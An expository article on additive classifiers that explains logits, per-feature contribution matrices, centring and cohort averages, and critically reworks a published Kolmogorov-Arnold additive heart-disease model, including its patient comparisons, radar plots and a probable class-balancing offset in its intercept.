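# Splitting a classifier's logit by feature: contribution matrices and their cohort averages

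## What an additive classifier is and how its logit splits by feature

An additive classifier is a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease, by adding up one term for each input. The inputs, such as age, smoking and cholesterol, are called features, though clinical papers often call them covariates. Because the terms are added, anyone can see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. This is useful in medicine and consumer credit, where someone may have to justify a single score. Biologists also use such models. For example, *SeqMaestro* (2026) includes an additive classifier with ten features that sorts human messenger RNAs by whether blocking the protein eIF4E reduces their translation.

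The terms add up to a logit, which a fixed formula converts into a probability.

### Odds, logits and the sigmoid

Take a patient whose risk of some disease is $p = 0.18$. The odds are the risk divided by its complement, $p/(1-p)$, here 0.18/0.82 or about 0.22. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For this patient it is about −1.5. A 50% risk has a logit of 0, smaller risks have negative logits and larger risks have positive ones. Risks of 1% and 99% have logits of about −4.6 and +4.6. Models add on this scale because a sum of terms, like a logit, can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that the older practice of fitting a straight line directly to yes-or-no data can yield "probabilities" outside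 that range.

The sigmoid function undoes the logit:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid turns a logit of −1.5 back into a probability of 0.18, and a logit of 0 back into 0.5. Its graph is S-shaped, steep around a logit of 0 and nearly flat at both ends.

### One curve per feature

An additive classifier with $M$ features has the form

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M)$$

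Here $\alpha$ is the intercept, which is the same for every patient, and $f_j$ is the shape function of feature $j$, which maps the feature's value to its term in the logit. For a given patient, that term is the feature's contribution. The definition allows no other terms, such as an extra amount for smokers over sixty.

Logistic regression, the standard risk model of clinical research, is the additive classifier whose shape functions are all straight lines, $f_j(x_j) = \beta_j x_j$. A straight line cannot represent a risk that is high at both ends of a range and low in the middle, or one that jumps at a threshold. Other additive classifiers can, and they differ mainly in how they learn their curves. The original method uses splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes its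 algorithm, which cycles through the features and refits each curve to what the other curves leave unexplained. Boosted trees build each curve from many small decision trees, and in InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* each finished curve is a lookup table from feature value to contribution. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature its own small neural network and trains the networks together. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network is a neural network that learns curves instead of weights, and *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks* (Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a single-layer version is an additive model. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) lists other variants, including models that force chosen curves to be monotone.

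Replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves can improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care and compared models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect). Logistic regression scored 0.791, the neural additive model 0.830 and the Explainable Boosting Machine 0.835. Boosted trees that could combine features freely scored 0.844. But in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, Chang (2026) expects little or no gain where straight lines already put patients in roughly the right order, and warns that flexible curves can overfit small samples.

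### A contribution matrix by hand

Suppose a model has two features, smoking and age, and an intercept of −2. Its smoking curve is 0 for non-smokers and 0.8 for smokers. Its age curve is 0.5 at age 50, 1.0 at 60 and 1.5 at 70. The following table shows the model's results for three patients.

| Patient | Smoking | Age | Intercept | Logit (row sum) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: non-smoker, 50 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
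| 2: smoker, 60 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 3: smoker, 70 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Column mean | 0.53 | 1.0 | −2 | −0.47 | |

The smoking, age and intercept columns of the three patients form the contribution matrix. For $N$ patients and $M$ features, it has $N$ rows and $M+1$ columns. Almodóvar and colleagues present the matrix in this form, but they keep a separate score for each of the two outcomes, so each entry is the difference between two curves. Summing a row and applying the sigmoid still gives that patient's probability. The paper also uses the mean of each column, the cohort average, to summarize each feature's average effect.

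### Changing one feature

Suppose that feature $j$ of one patient changes from $a$ to $b$ and everything else stays as it is. Write $R$ for the sum of the patient's other contributions. The logit was $\alpha + f_j(a) + R$ and becomes $\alpha + f_j(b) + R$. Subtract, and both $\alpha$ and $R$ cancel:

$$\Delta\operatorname{logit} = f_j(b) - f_j(a)$$

A given change in one feature shifts the logit by the same amount whatever the other features are. If patient 1 takes up smoking, the logit goes from −1.5 to −0.7; if patient 3 had never smoked, it would be −0.5 instead of 0.3. The difference is 0.8 in both cases. Chang states this as a formal proposition and concludes that a plot of $f_j$ shows the feature's whole effect on the logit, so there is no need to specify the other features' values.

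This describes the model's arithmetic and does not imply that a real patient who gives up smoking lowers their true logit by 0.8. If smoking does more harm to older people, an additive classifier has no term for that interaction. The separate curves may then absorb part of the joint effect in a misleading way, as Chang acknowledges.

### Single entries need a reference

Now add a constant $c$ to every entry in one column and subtract $c$ from every entry in another. Each row gains $c$ and loses $c$, so no row sum changes, and no probability does either. Zhang and colleagues write it for two features:

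$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + c\big) + \big(f_2(x_2) - c\big)$$

The intercept can be one of the two columns. Outcome data cannot determine $c$, because they constrain only the sum.

This can easily happen by accident. The age curve in the example is a straight line, 0.05 for each year above 40, so the model is a logistic regression. Software that takes age in years will report the same model with an age coefficient of 0.05 and an intercept of −4, and the three age contributions become 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. The predictions don't change, but the 60-year-old's age now contributes 3.0 instead of 1.0, and the column mean for age goes from about twice that for smoking to nearly six times. Both versions are correct, but the first measures age from 40 and the second from birth.

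A single entry therefore has meaning only relative to a stated reference. Chang infers from the proposition above that a patient's $f_j(x_j)$ is exactly feature $j$'s contribution to the decision and can serve as its risk score, but this holds only after we choose where the curve is zero. Differences between patients don't depend on that choice, because any constant added to a column cancels. In both versions of the model, patient 3's row minus patient 1's row is 0.8 for smoking and 1.0 for age, or 1.8 in total.

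If the model's logit is known for every combination of feature values, two curves for the same feature can differ only by a constant, because moving feature $j$ from $a$ to $b$ with the other features fixed changes the logit by exactly $f_j(b) - f_j(a)$. When features depend on one another, some combinations never occur, and quite different curves may fit the data about equally well.

### Centring

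The usual way to settle the constants is centring: take the mean of each column, subtract it from every entry in that column, and add it to the intercept. This is only a shift of constants, so the predictions stay put. The example becomes:

| Patient | Smoking | Age | Intercept | Logit (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: non-smoker, 50 | −0.53 | −0.5 | −0.47 | −1.5 |
| 2: smoker, 60 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.2 |
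| 3: smoker, 70 | 0.27 | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.3 |

Counting age from birth gives the same table, as intended. Each feature column now averages zero, and each entry is the difference between a patient's contribution and the cohort mean for that feature. Patient 2's age contribution is 0 because 60 is the cohort's average age, so the 0 does not mean that age doesn't matter for this patient.

Agarwal and colleagues centre their curves over the training data and give the model a single intercept. Positive contributions then raise the probability above a baseline and negative ones lower it. Centring also lets them drop a feature by setting its column to zero without biasing the predictions. The baseline generally differs from the average predicted probability, because the sigmoid of a mean is not usually the mean of the sigmoids. Here the sigmoid of the centred intercept, −0.47, is 0.39, while the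 three predicted probabilities average 0.40. The gap can be larger in a cohort with more varied risks.

Centring is one of several conventions. In mgcv, a widely used spline package for R, each smooth curve sums to zero over the data by default. Wood's *Identifiability constraints*, a page in the package's documentation, also describes an option that makes a curve pass through zero at a point the user chooses, and notes that constraints other than the default lead to wider confidence bands. The first table uses a similar convention for smoking by setting non-smokers to zero. Its advantage is that the entries do not depend on who else is in the cohort, whereas centred entries do. In the example, a smoker's centred entry is 0.27 because two of the three patients smoke. In a cohort where one in ten smoked, it would be 0.72, and a non-smoker's would be −0.08. The difference between smoker and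 non-smoker is 0.8 in both cohorts.

### What a contribution does to a risk

Adding 0.8 to a logit multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2, for every patient, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting risk. At a risk of 1%, the odds go from 0.0101 to 0.0225 and the risk rises to about 2.2%. At 18%, the odds go from 0.22 to 0.49 and the risk rises to about 33%. The same entry in the contribution matrix therefore raises the risk by roughly one percentage point for a patient who starts at 1%, fifteen for one who starts at 18%, and less than three for one who starts at 95%.

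People find this conversion hard. Dervovic and colleagues give the example of a coefficient of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by five. It raises one person's probability from 10% to about 36% and another's from 25% to about 62%, so only the second person crosses a 50% threshold for "high risk". They tested AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of 36. Each participant saw the coefficients of a small logistic regression, one input with its output, and a change to one feature. They then chose the size of the resulting change in the output from four options or answered "don't know". "Don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers.

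The same people did better on a linearised version of each model, which replaces the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Their success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval), but only 3 to 16 points higher when they just had to say whether the output would go up or down. Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, so the study shows how badly people guess a logit's behaviour from a few examples. People who know about the sigmoid and have a calculator might do better.

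With the linearised version, a contribution of 0.8 always adds about 15 percentage points until the line reaches its cut-off. Every risk below about 7% becomes 0, and every risk above about 93% becomes 1. The patient at 1% would therefore show no change on taking up smoking, which makes the method a poor fit for rare diseases.

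## Two patients in a heart disease model

Almodóvar and colleagues fitted an additive classifier to survey records of heart disease and published it as a formula of a few lines, so readers can compute the rows of its contribution matrix with a calculator. The paper describes two people in detail, Patients A and B, who differ in three features. The model puts A's risk at about a quarter and B's at about four fifths, though neither had heart disease.

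### One spline per feature

The Kolmogorov-Arnold Additive Model (KAAM) takes its name from a theorem of the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of $M$ variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

$$f = \Phi_1(s_1) + \Phi_2(s_2) + \dots + \Phi_{2M+1}(s_{2M+1}), \qquad s_q = \phi_{q,1}(x_1) + \dots + \phi_{q,M}(x_M)$$

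The inner sums $s_q$ combine the features, and the outer functions $\Phi_q$ transform each sum nonlinearly, which lets features interact. KAAM keeps a single layer of curves and drops the outer functions, so it cannot represent interactions. Almodóvar and colleagues accept this limitation because they hypothesize that additive models capture enough in many clinical tasks. As a check, they also trained Logistic-KAN, a related model that can have more layers and combine features.

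Each curve starts as a spline, and training adjusts its shape. A penalty shrinks curves the model doesn't need. Almodóvar and colleagues then replace each spline with a short expression that closely matches it, such as a stretched and shifted sine. This changed the AUC on the test patients only slightly, from 0.914 with the splines to 0.911 with the expressions and 0.913 with the expressions after rounding their coefficients.

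Rounding also raised the accuracy at a 50% cut-off from 0.825 to 0.851, and Almodóvar and colleagues suggest that it may protect slightly against overfitting. But the AUC hardly changed, so rounding probably just moved a few patients across the cut-off. In a test set of about 200, five patients would be enough to explain the gain in accuracy.

### Data and results

The data come from a health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Almodóvar and colleagues used 1,000 of the 253,680 available records, to imitate the amount of data a clinical study might have. In 9.4% of the records, the person had had heart disease or a heart attack. The model's "risk" is therefore the probability that someone already has this history, not the probability of a future event. Some features, such as poor general health or difficulty walking, may be consequences of heart disease.

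The table gives results for the test patients, with 95% confidence intervals for the AUC. The model flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 50%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flagged.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) | 0.31 | 0.81 |
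| Random forest | 0.90 (0.83–0.95) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| KAAM | 0.90 (0.84–0.95) | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Logistic-KAN | 0.91 (0.84–0.96) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Neural additive model | 0.38 (0.26–0.49) | 0 | 0 |

Only about 20 of the test patients had heart disease, so the intervals are wide and the top four models are indistinguishable on AUC. KAAM's curves did almost no better than logistic regression's straight lines. Logistic-KAN, which could have learned interactions, did about as well, so the data don't show a benefit from interactions either. Across all six health datasets in the paper, neither logistic regression nor KAAM was reliably worse than the best model on any metric in pairwise significance tests. The reason to use KAAM here is that it is as accurate as the alternatives and its logit is easy to split by feature.

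The neural additive model failed. Its AUC of 0.38 means that it tended to rank patients with heart disease below patients without it, and it never flagged anyone. An ordinary neural network failed in the same way, with the same AUC. When tuning the other models, Almodóvar and colleagues tried class balancing, which gives the rare positive cases as much total weight as the common negative ones, but they did not try it for these two. That could explain why the two models never flagged a patient, though not why their ranking was worse than chance. Agarwal and colleagues got good results from neural additive models on intensive care data, so the failure probably reflects the small sample and the training set-up more than the method.

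### The formula

The dataset has 22 features, and the published formula uses eight:

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{logit}(p) = {} & -4.27 + 0.51\,\text{DiffWalk} + 0.49\,\text{HighChol} + 1.4\,\text{Sex} \\
& + 0.21\,\text{Smoker} + 0.82\,\text{Stroke} \\
& + 1.14\sin(0.79\,\text{Age} + 0.6) - 1.08\sin(0.8\,\text{Age} - 2.60) \\
& + 0.13\cos(1.43\,\text{PhysHlth} - 7.44) \\
& + 1.17\tanh(0.63\,\text{GenHlth} + 0.91) \\
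& + 0.74\tanh(0.71\,\text{GenHlth} + 0.86)
\end{aligned}$$

Five features take only the values 0 and 1: difficulty walking, high cholesterol, smoking and a past stroke (1 for yes), and sex (1 for men). A straight line can represent any function of a two-valued feature, so each of these needs one coefficient. The other three are age, the number of recent days of poor physical health, and self-rated general health, where a higher value means worse health. Almodóvar and colleagues standardise these three by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so an age of 0 is the average and an age of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1.

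Age and general health each have two terms, which together form one shape function. There are probably two because the model keeps a separate curve for each outcome and the logit is their difference. The age function is −0.49 at one standard deviation below the mean, 1.20 at the mean and 2.17 at one standard deviation above. It rises by 1.69 over the first step and 0.97 over the second, and is nearly flat beyond that. Almodóvar and colleagues describe age as raising the risk nonlinearly beyond a certain threshold, but in their formula the curve is steepest below the average age.

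### The rows of Patients A and B

Patient A is a woman of almost exactly average age who has never smoked. Patient B is a man who smokes and is about fifteen years older. The survey records age in five-year bands, and the spacing of the standardised values implies that he is three bands above her. Their answers on the other five features are the same.

A's age contribution, with angles in radians, is

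$$1.14\sin(0.591) - 1.08\sin(-2.609) = 0.635 + 0.549 = 1.18$$

The other entries follow in the same way. The table shows rounded entries, but the totals come from unrounded ones.

| Feature | A's value | A's contribution | B's value | B's contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.011 | 1.18 | 0.972 | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| Sex | woman | 0 | man | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Smoking | no | 0 | yes | 0.21 | 0.21 |
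| General health | 0.457 | 1.59 | 0.457 | 1.59 | 0 |
| High cholesterol | yes | 0.49 | yes | 0.49 | 0 |
| Physical health | −0.487 | −0.04 | −0.487 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Difficulty walking | no | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke | no | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Intercept | | −4.27 | | −4.27 | 0 |
| Logit | | −1.04 | | 1.54 | 2.59 |
| Risk | | 0.26 | | 0.82 | |

The largest feature entry in A's row is 1.59 for general health, followed by 1.18 for age. Neither number means much alone, because these columns are not centred. The age curve crosses zero at about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean, so even a person of average age gets a large positive entry. The last column does not have this problem. It splits the 2.59 gap between the two logits into 1.40 for sex, 0.98 for age and 0.21 for smoking.

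Sex multiplies the odds by about 4.1, age by 2.7 and smoking by 1.2, so B's odds are about 13 times A's. The difference in risk has no such unique split in percentage points. Changing only A's sex raises her risk from 26% to 59%, or 33 points. If we change her age and smoking first, changing her sex raises the risk from 54% to 82%, or 29 points.

### Why the printed risks differ

The paper gives A's risk as 0.244 in the text and 0.250 in a table, and B's as 0.808 and 0.813. The formula gives 0.26 for A and 0.82 for B. These differences are small, but too large to come from rounding. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals changes the logit by at most about 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, while the printed risks imply logits 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the formula's for A and 0.07 to 0.11 lower for B.

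The tables seem to be left over from an earlier draft. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Almodóvar and colleagues printed slightly different coefficients, which give 0.250 for A and 0.816 for B. The value for A matches the table exactly, and the value for B is within rounding error. The November 2025 revision changed the formula but kept the old tables. The risks in the revised text may come from the splines themselves, which the formula only approximates.

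Most coefficients barely changed between the versions, but the curve for physical health changed direction. In the earlier formula, going from few days of poor physical health to nearly three standard deviations above the mean raises the risk of a woman who is like A but smokes from 0.291 to 0.320. In the revised formula, it lowers her risk from 0.303 to 0.283. The contributions from physical health are so small that their direction could reverse with little effect on the model's accuracy. This doesn't affect how the gap between A and B splits by feature, because they have the same physical health. The gap is 2.59 in both formulas.

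### A high score for a man without heart disease

B's row accounts for his score exactly, but that does not show the score is right, and B did not have heart disease. One such case would not count against a model, because at a risk of 82%, 18% of people like B would be healthy. KAAM's precision in the results table is stronger evidence that its predicted risks are too high. Only 35% of the patients it flagged, those with a predicted risk above 50%, had heart disease (95% confidence interval 22 to 49%). More than half would have had it if the predicted risks matched real frequencies.

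Class balancing would produce this pattern. Almodóvar and colleagues list it as a possible setting for KAAM but do not report whether the final heart model used it. With 9.4% positive cases, balancing multiplies the odds by roughly 9.6, which adds about 2.26 to every logit. If the model used it, subtracting 2.26 from the intercept would undo the effect and lower A's risk to about 3.5% and B's to about 33%.

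The correction changes only the intercept column, so the feature entries, the gap of 2.59 and its three parts all stay the same. A doctor who read only the feature columns could not tell a model that puts B at 82% from one that puts him at 33%.

*Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025), which studies datasets in which one class is rare, describes a network that classified a set of proteins badly, although its curve for one of the features was as easy to read as those of better models. The paper counts this as an advantage, because a reader can see in the curve why the model fails. A reader can find a fault in the shape of a curve this way, but has to compare predicted risks with outcomes to find a fault in the intercept, like the one that probably affects B.

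### Finding similar patients

Almodóvar and colleagues propose a way to make that comparison for a single patient. For a new patient, their method looks up the training patients with the most similar rows in the contribution matrix, so that a doctor can see what happened to them. The distance between patients $i$ and $k$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between their rows:

$$d(i,k) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(f_j(x_{ij}) - f_j(x_{kj})\big)^2}$$

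Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for patient $i$. Centring does not change the distance. A and B are 1.72 apart. Two patients who differ only in sex are 1.40 apart, while two who differ only in smoking are 0.21 apart. Both pairs would be equally far apart on the raw 0-or-1 features, but here the model's curves determine how much each difference adds to the distance.

None of A's five nearest neighbours had heart disease, and the model gave all of them risks below 50%. (The table's caption describes most of them as false positives, but by the table's own figures they are true negatives.) One of the five reported far more days of poor physical health than A, nearly three standard deviations above the mean. A doctor might hesitate to call these two women similar, but the physical health curve is so shallow that this difference adds little to the distance between them.

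The model gave all five of B's nearest neighbours risks above 80%, but only one of them had heart disease. Almodóvar and colleagues take this as a warning that the model overestimates risk for people like B and that B himself may be a false positive. The first claim is well supported, because if the true risk in this group were 81%, a sample of five would include at most one case less than 1% of the time.

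The second part is weaker, because the warning is hardly specific to B. About 65% of the test patients whom KAAM flagged did not have heart disease. At that rate, at least four out of five flagged patients would be healthy about 43% of the time, whoever was at the centre of the group. A flagged patient who did have heart disease would often have mostly healthy neighbours too. B's one neighbour with the disease matches him on seven of the eight features and differs only in having had slightly more days of poor physical health. Their rows are almost the same, so a doctor relying on the rows couldn't tell which man had the disease.

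Two patients with similar rows can also differ in any feature that the formula leaves out, because those features don't add to the distance between rows. The survey recorded 14 such features.

### Can people read the contributions?

All of this assumes that a reader can interpret a number like 0.98 on the logit scale. In the study by Dervovic and colleagues, AI practitioners mostly could not say how far a change in one feature would move the output of a small logistic regression. The researchers invited 101 people at their bank, and 46 responded. They analysed the 36 who got through three practice scenarios and answered more than 35% of the questions. The ten they excluded may well have found the task harder, so the results could overstate people's ability. Each scenario had two features, far fewer than most clinical models have.

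The participants also did not seem to notice how much their performance differed between the two models. When asked which was easier to use, most chose neither. Slightly fewer chose the linearised version, on which they had done much better, and one person chose logistic regression. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that systems that offer explanations should let people check that they have understood them.

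A contribution matrix spares readers one step of that task. The participants saw coefficients and had to multiply them by the change in the feature, whereas a row already contains the product. The step from logit to probability remains, and that is the one that the linearised version removes. Its line is the three-piece one that fits the sigmoid best in squared error:

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{5.2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

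Dividing each contribution by 5.2 converts it to an amount of probability. The linearised risks are 0.30 for patient A and 0.80 for patient B, compared with 0.26 and 0.82 from the sigmoid. The gap of 50 percentage points between the linearised risks is the sum of 27 for sex, 19 for age and 4 for smoking, and these amounts don't depend on the order in which we take the features.

This is much easier to explain to a patient, and it ranks cases almost as well. On eight public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, Dervovic and colleagues found that linearising a model lowered its AUC by at most 0.003. A small drop is expected, since the line preserves the order of any two patients who are not both at the same cut-off. The match between predicted and actual frequencies worsened somewhat more, and on data from the lender Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models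 were exactly 0 or 1. The heart model might have similar trouble. If its risks need the correction for class balancing, A's 3.5% would fall below the cut-off and the linearised version would put her risk at zero.

Dervovic and colleagues did not test clinicians or medical models. Recent studies with clinicians mostly concern SHAP, a method that splits any model's output into one amount per feature by averaging over the orders in which the features could be added. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, cite an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians considered a model's advice on ordering blood products before operations. Explanations written for clinicians scored higher on acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP charts. They also cite a study of 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions with a model's help. The doctors'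 self-reported trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the model. Some relied on it too much and others too little.

Barbu and colleagues ran their own comparison with five people from healthcare, from medical students to practising clinicians. The task was again heart disease, this time with a decision tree and the records of 297 Cleveland Clinic patients. Each participant answered questions using a conventional dashboard and a chatbot, which both showed the same SHAP values. Participants found the chatbot easier to start using and better for focusing on one patient, while the dashboard let them see the whole model and the individual case side by side. All three who gave interviews wanted the two tools combined.

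Five people are too few to show which display leads to more correct answers. Both displays used the same SHAP values, so comparing them also can't isolate how well anyone understood those values. The experiment with surgeons and physicians measured acceptance, trust and usability. A doctor could rate a chart highly on all three and still misjudge how an age contribution of 0.98 changes a patient's risk.

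## The average patient in the heart disease model

Almodóvar and colleagues also use the contribution matrix to describe a whole cohort. They take the mean of every column and collect the means in a vector, with the intercept at the end:

$$\delta = (\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M,\alpha), \qquad \delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_j(x_{ij})$$

They write that this average vector summarizes each feature's average effect, and they also use it as an "average patient" with whom a doctor can compare a real one. The second use works better, because a column mean depends partly on arbitrary choices that do not affect a patient's distance from that mean.

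### What a column mean measures

The published formula gives men a sex contribution of 1.40 and women 0, so the column mean is 1.40 times the share of men, or 0.70 in a cohort that is half men. Coding women as 1 and men as 0 would give the same model with an intercept of −2.87 and a contribution of −1.40 for women and 0 for men. The column mean in that cohort would then be −0.70, so the "average effect" of sex would switch from raising the risk to lowering it, although every prediction would stay the same.

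Centring settles the constant but leaves nothing to report, because every entry of the average vector except the intercept is then zero.

Some features have a natural reference, such as never having had a stroke, but even then the mean depends on both the size of the effect and how common the feature is. A past stroke adds 0.82 to the logit. If one patient in twenty had had one, the column mean would be 0.04. High cholesterol adds 0.49, but if half the cohort had it, the mean would be 0.25. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. A feature that adds 2 for half of the patients and subtracts 2 for the other half has a mean of zero, the same as a feature the model ignores.

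### Deviations and gaps between cohorts

A patient's deviation from the mean, $f_j(x_{ij}) - \delta_j$, is simply the centred contribution, so constants cancel and it has none of these problems.

The same cancellation lets us compare two cohorts. The gap between the mean logits of cohorts $G$ and $H$ splits exactly into one term per feature:

$$\overline{\operatorname{logit}}_G - \overline{\operatorname{logit}}_H = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(\delta_j^{G} - \delta_j^{H}\right)$$

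The intercept drops out because it is the same for everyone. For example, we can run two invented cohorts through the heart formula. In cohort 1, everyone is of average age, 40% are men and 30% smoke. In cohort 2, half the people are one standard deviation younger than average and half one standard deviation older, 60% are men and 50% smoke. Everyone in both cohorts has Patient A's values for the other five features.

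| Column | Mean in cohort 1 | Mean in cohort 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.200 | 0.841 | −0.359 |
| Sex | 0.560 | 0.840 | 0.280 |
| Smoking | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Other five features | 2.042 | 2.042 | 0 |
| Intercept | −4.270 | −4.270 | 0 |
| Mean logit | −0.405 | −0.442 | −0.037 |

The mean logits are almost equal only because two larger differences nearly cancel. The mean age contribution differs between the cohorts even though their average age is the same. The age curve rises steeply below the average and flattens above it, so the younger half of cohort 2 loses more than the older half gains.

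This split is exact for logits but not for risks. If age, sex and smoking are unrelated within each cohort, the mean risk is 40.9% in cohort 1 and 42.8% in cohort 2. Cohort 2 has the higher mean risk despite its lower mean logit because its logits are more spread out.

One cohort can also be a subset of the other. In the three-patient example from the first section, the two smokers have a mean logit 0.52 above the cohort's. Smoking accounts for 0.27 of this difference, and age for the other 0.25, since the smokers are also older. Almodóvar and colleagues suggest using such subgroup averages as alternative baselines, so that a doctor could compare a patient with others of the same age group or disease stage. A patient's deviations then depend on the subgroup chosen. For example, Patient A's sex contribution is below the average of a mixed cohort, but her deviation is zero when she is compared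 only with women.

### The radar plot

To show how a patient differs from the average, Almodóvar and colleagues draw a probability radar plot, which has one ray per feature. The starting point is the average vector, whose entries sum to the mean logit. For each feature, the method replaces that feature's mean with the patient's own contribution, leaves all the other means in place, and applies the sigmoid:

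$$r_j = \sigma\left(\alpha + \sum_{k \ne j} \delta_k + f_j(x_{ij})\right)$$

The result is the length of the ray. One polygon joins the ends of the rays and represents the patient, and another marks the baseline, $\sigma(\alpha + \sum_k \delta_k)$. If a ray extends past the baseline, its feature raises the patient's risk relative to the average.

In the three-patient example, the column means are 0.53 for smoking and 1.0 for age, and the intercept is −2, so the baseline logit is −0.47, a risk of 0.39. Patient 3 is a smoker aged 70, with contributions of 0.8 for smoking and 1.5 for age. Replacing only the smoking mean with 0.8 gives a logit of −0.2 and a smoking ray of 0.45. Replacing only the age mean with 1.5 gives a logit of 0.03 and an age ray of 0.51.

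Measuring age from birth instead of from 40 does not move the age ray, which stays at a logit of −4 + 0.53 + 3.5 = 0.03. Each ray depends only on the mean logit and one deviation, and shifting constants between columns changes neither.

The average patient may not resemble any actual patient. Sex contributes either 0 or 1.40 to the logit, never the mean, and the other four yes-or-no features also contribute one of two values. If half the heart cohort were men, the sex ray would be at about 12% for every woman and 36% for every man, and nobody would be at the baseline of 22%.

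The average patient also differs from a patient with average feature values. In their general description of the plot, Almodóvar and colleagues set the other features to their population averages, but their equation averages the contributions. The two methods agree when a feature's curve is a straight line. The age curve, however, contributes 1.20 at the average age, which is more than its mean contribution (about 0.88 if standardised ages followed a normal distribution).

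Almodóvar and colleagues count age among Patient A's high-risk values, although her age is almost exactly average. This is probably because many younger people pull the mean age contribution down. Her age contribution of 1.18 is about 0.3 above that estimated mean, which would put her age ray at roughly 28% against a baseline of 22%.

The rays are probabilities, so they do not add up to the patient's risk, and they change with the intercept. Suppose three of a patient's contributions are each 1 above the mean and the rest are average. With the published heart model's baseline, each of the three rays reaches 43% and the patient's risk is 85%. Correcting for class balancing, as in the previous section, subtracts 2.26 from the intercept. This leaves the patient's deviations unchanged but reduces the three rays to 7% each and the risk to 37%.

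### A baseline of 21.8%

The radar plot for Patients A and B gives an average risk of 0.218, which is the sigmoid of the mean logit, −1.28. This can differ a lot from the mean of the individual risks in the cohort. For example, two patients with logits of −4 and 2 have a mean risk of 0.45, but the sigmoid of their mean logit is 0.27.

Only 9.4% of the people in the data had heart disease, less than half the baseline. Averaging on the logit scale cannot explain a discrepancy this large. In the published formula, no one's logit can exceed about 3.4, even with every yes-or-no risk factor present and every curve at its highest point. With that limit and a mean logit of −1.28, the model's predicted risks must average at least about 21.7%, more than twice the observed share.

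Ordinary training would not produce this. Fitting the intercept of a logistic model makes the predicted risks of the training patients sum to the number of cases, so they should average 9.4%. Class balancing would raise the predicted risks, and KAAM's low precision was already a sign of it.

The size of the discrepancy is also consistent with class balancing. Subtracting 2.26 from the mean logit gives −3.54, a baseline risk of 2.8%. For the corrected risks to average 9.4%, the logits would need a standard deviation of about 2.0 if they were normally distributed. That is plausible in a model where the logits of A and B differ by 2.59 because of three features. Class balancing is therefore very likely the explanation, although the paper does not confirm it.

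Almodóvar and colleagues describe Patient A as low-risk, but her reported risk of 0.244 is slightly above that of the average patient.

### Column variance and mean absolute contribution

Since column means can't rank features, Almodóvar and colleagues rank them by column variance instead. If a column hardly varies, the feature adds about the same amount for everyone and does little to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Changing the reference only adds a constant to each column, which doesn't change its variance.

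They warn that this measure is sensitive to the scale of the features and rely on standardisation to limit the problem. Once a model is trained, however, changing a feature's units does not affect the measure. Converting age from years to months divides the slope of the age curve by twelve, and every contribution stays the same. Scale can matter during training, because the penalty on unneeded curves may affect features differently depending on their units.

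The heart model's features, from highest column variance to lowest, are age, sex, general health, high cholesterol, difficulty walking, stroke, smoking and physical health. In the first version of the paper, Almodóvar and colleagues named age, general health and stroke as the most relevant, and the revision replaced stroke with sex. Column variance supports the revision. The column variance of a yes-or-no feature with coefficient $b$ and share $q$ of "yes" answers is $b^2q(1-q)$. For stroke this is at most 0.17, which would require half the cohort to have had a stroke. For sex it exceeds 0.17 as long as men and women each make up at least a tenth of the cohort.

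The variances of the columns do not add up to the variance of the logit, which also contains the covariances between columns:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{logit}) = \sum_{j} \operatorname{Var}(f_j) + 2\sum_{j<k} \operatorname{Cov}(f_j, f_k)$$

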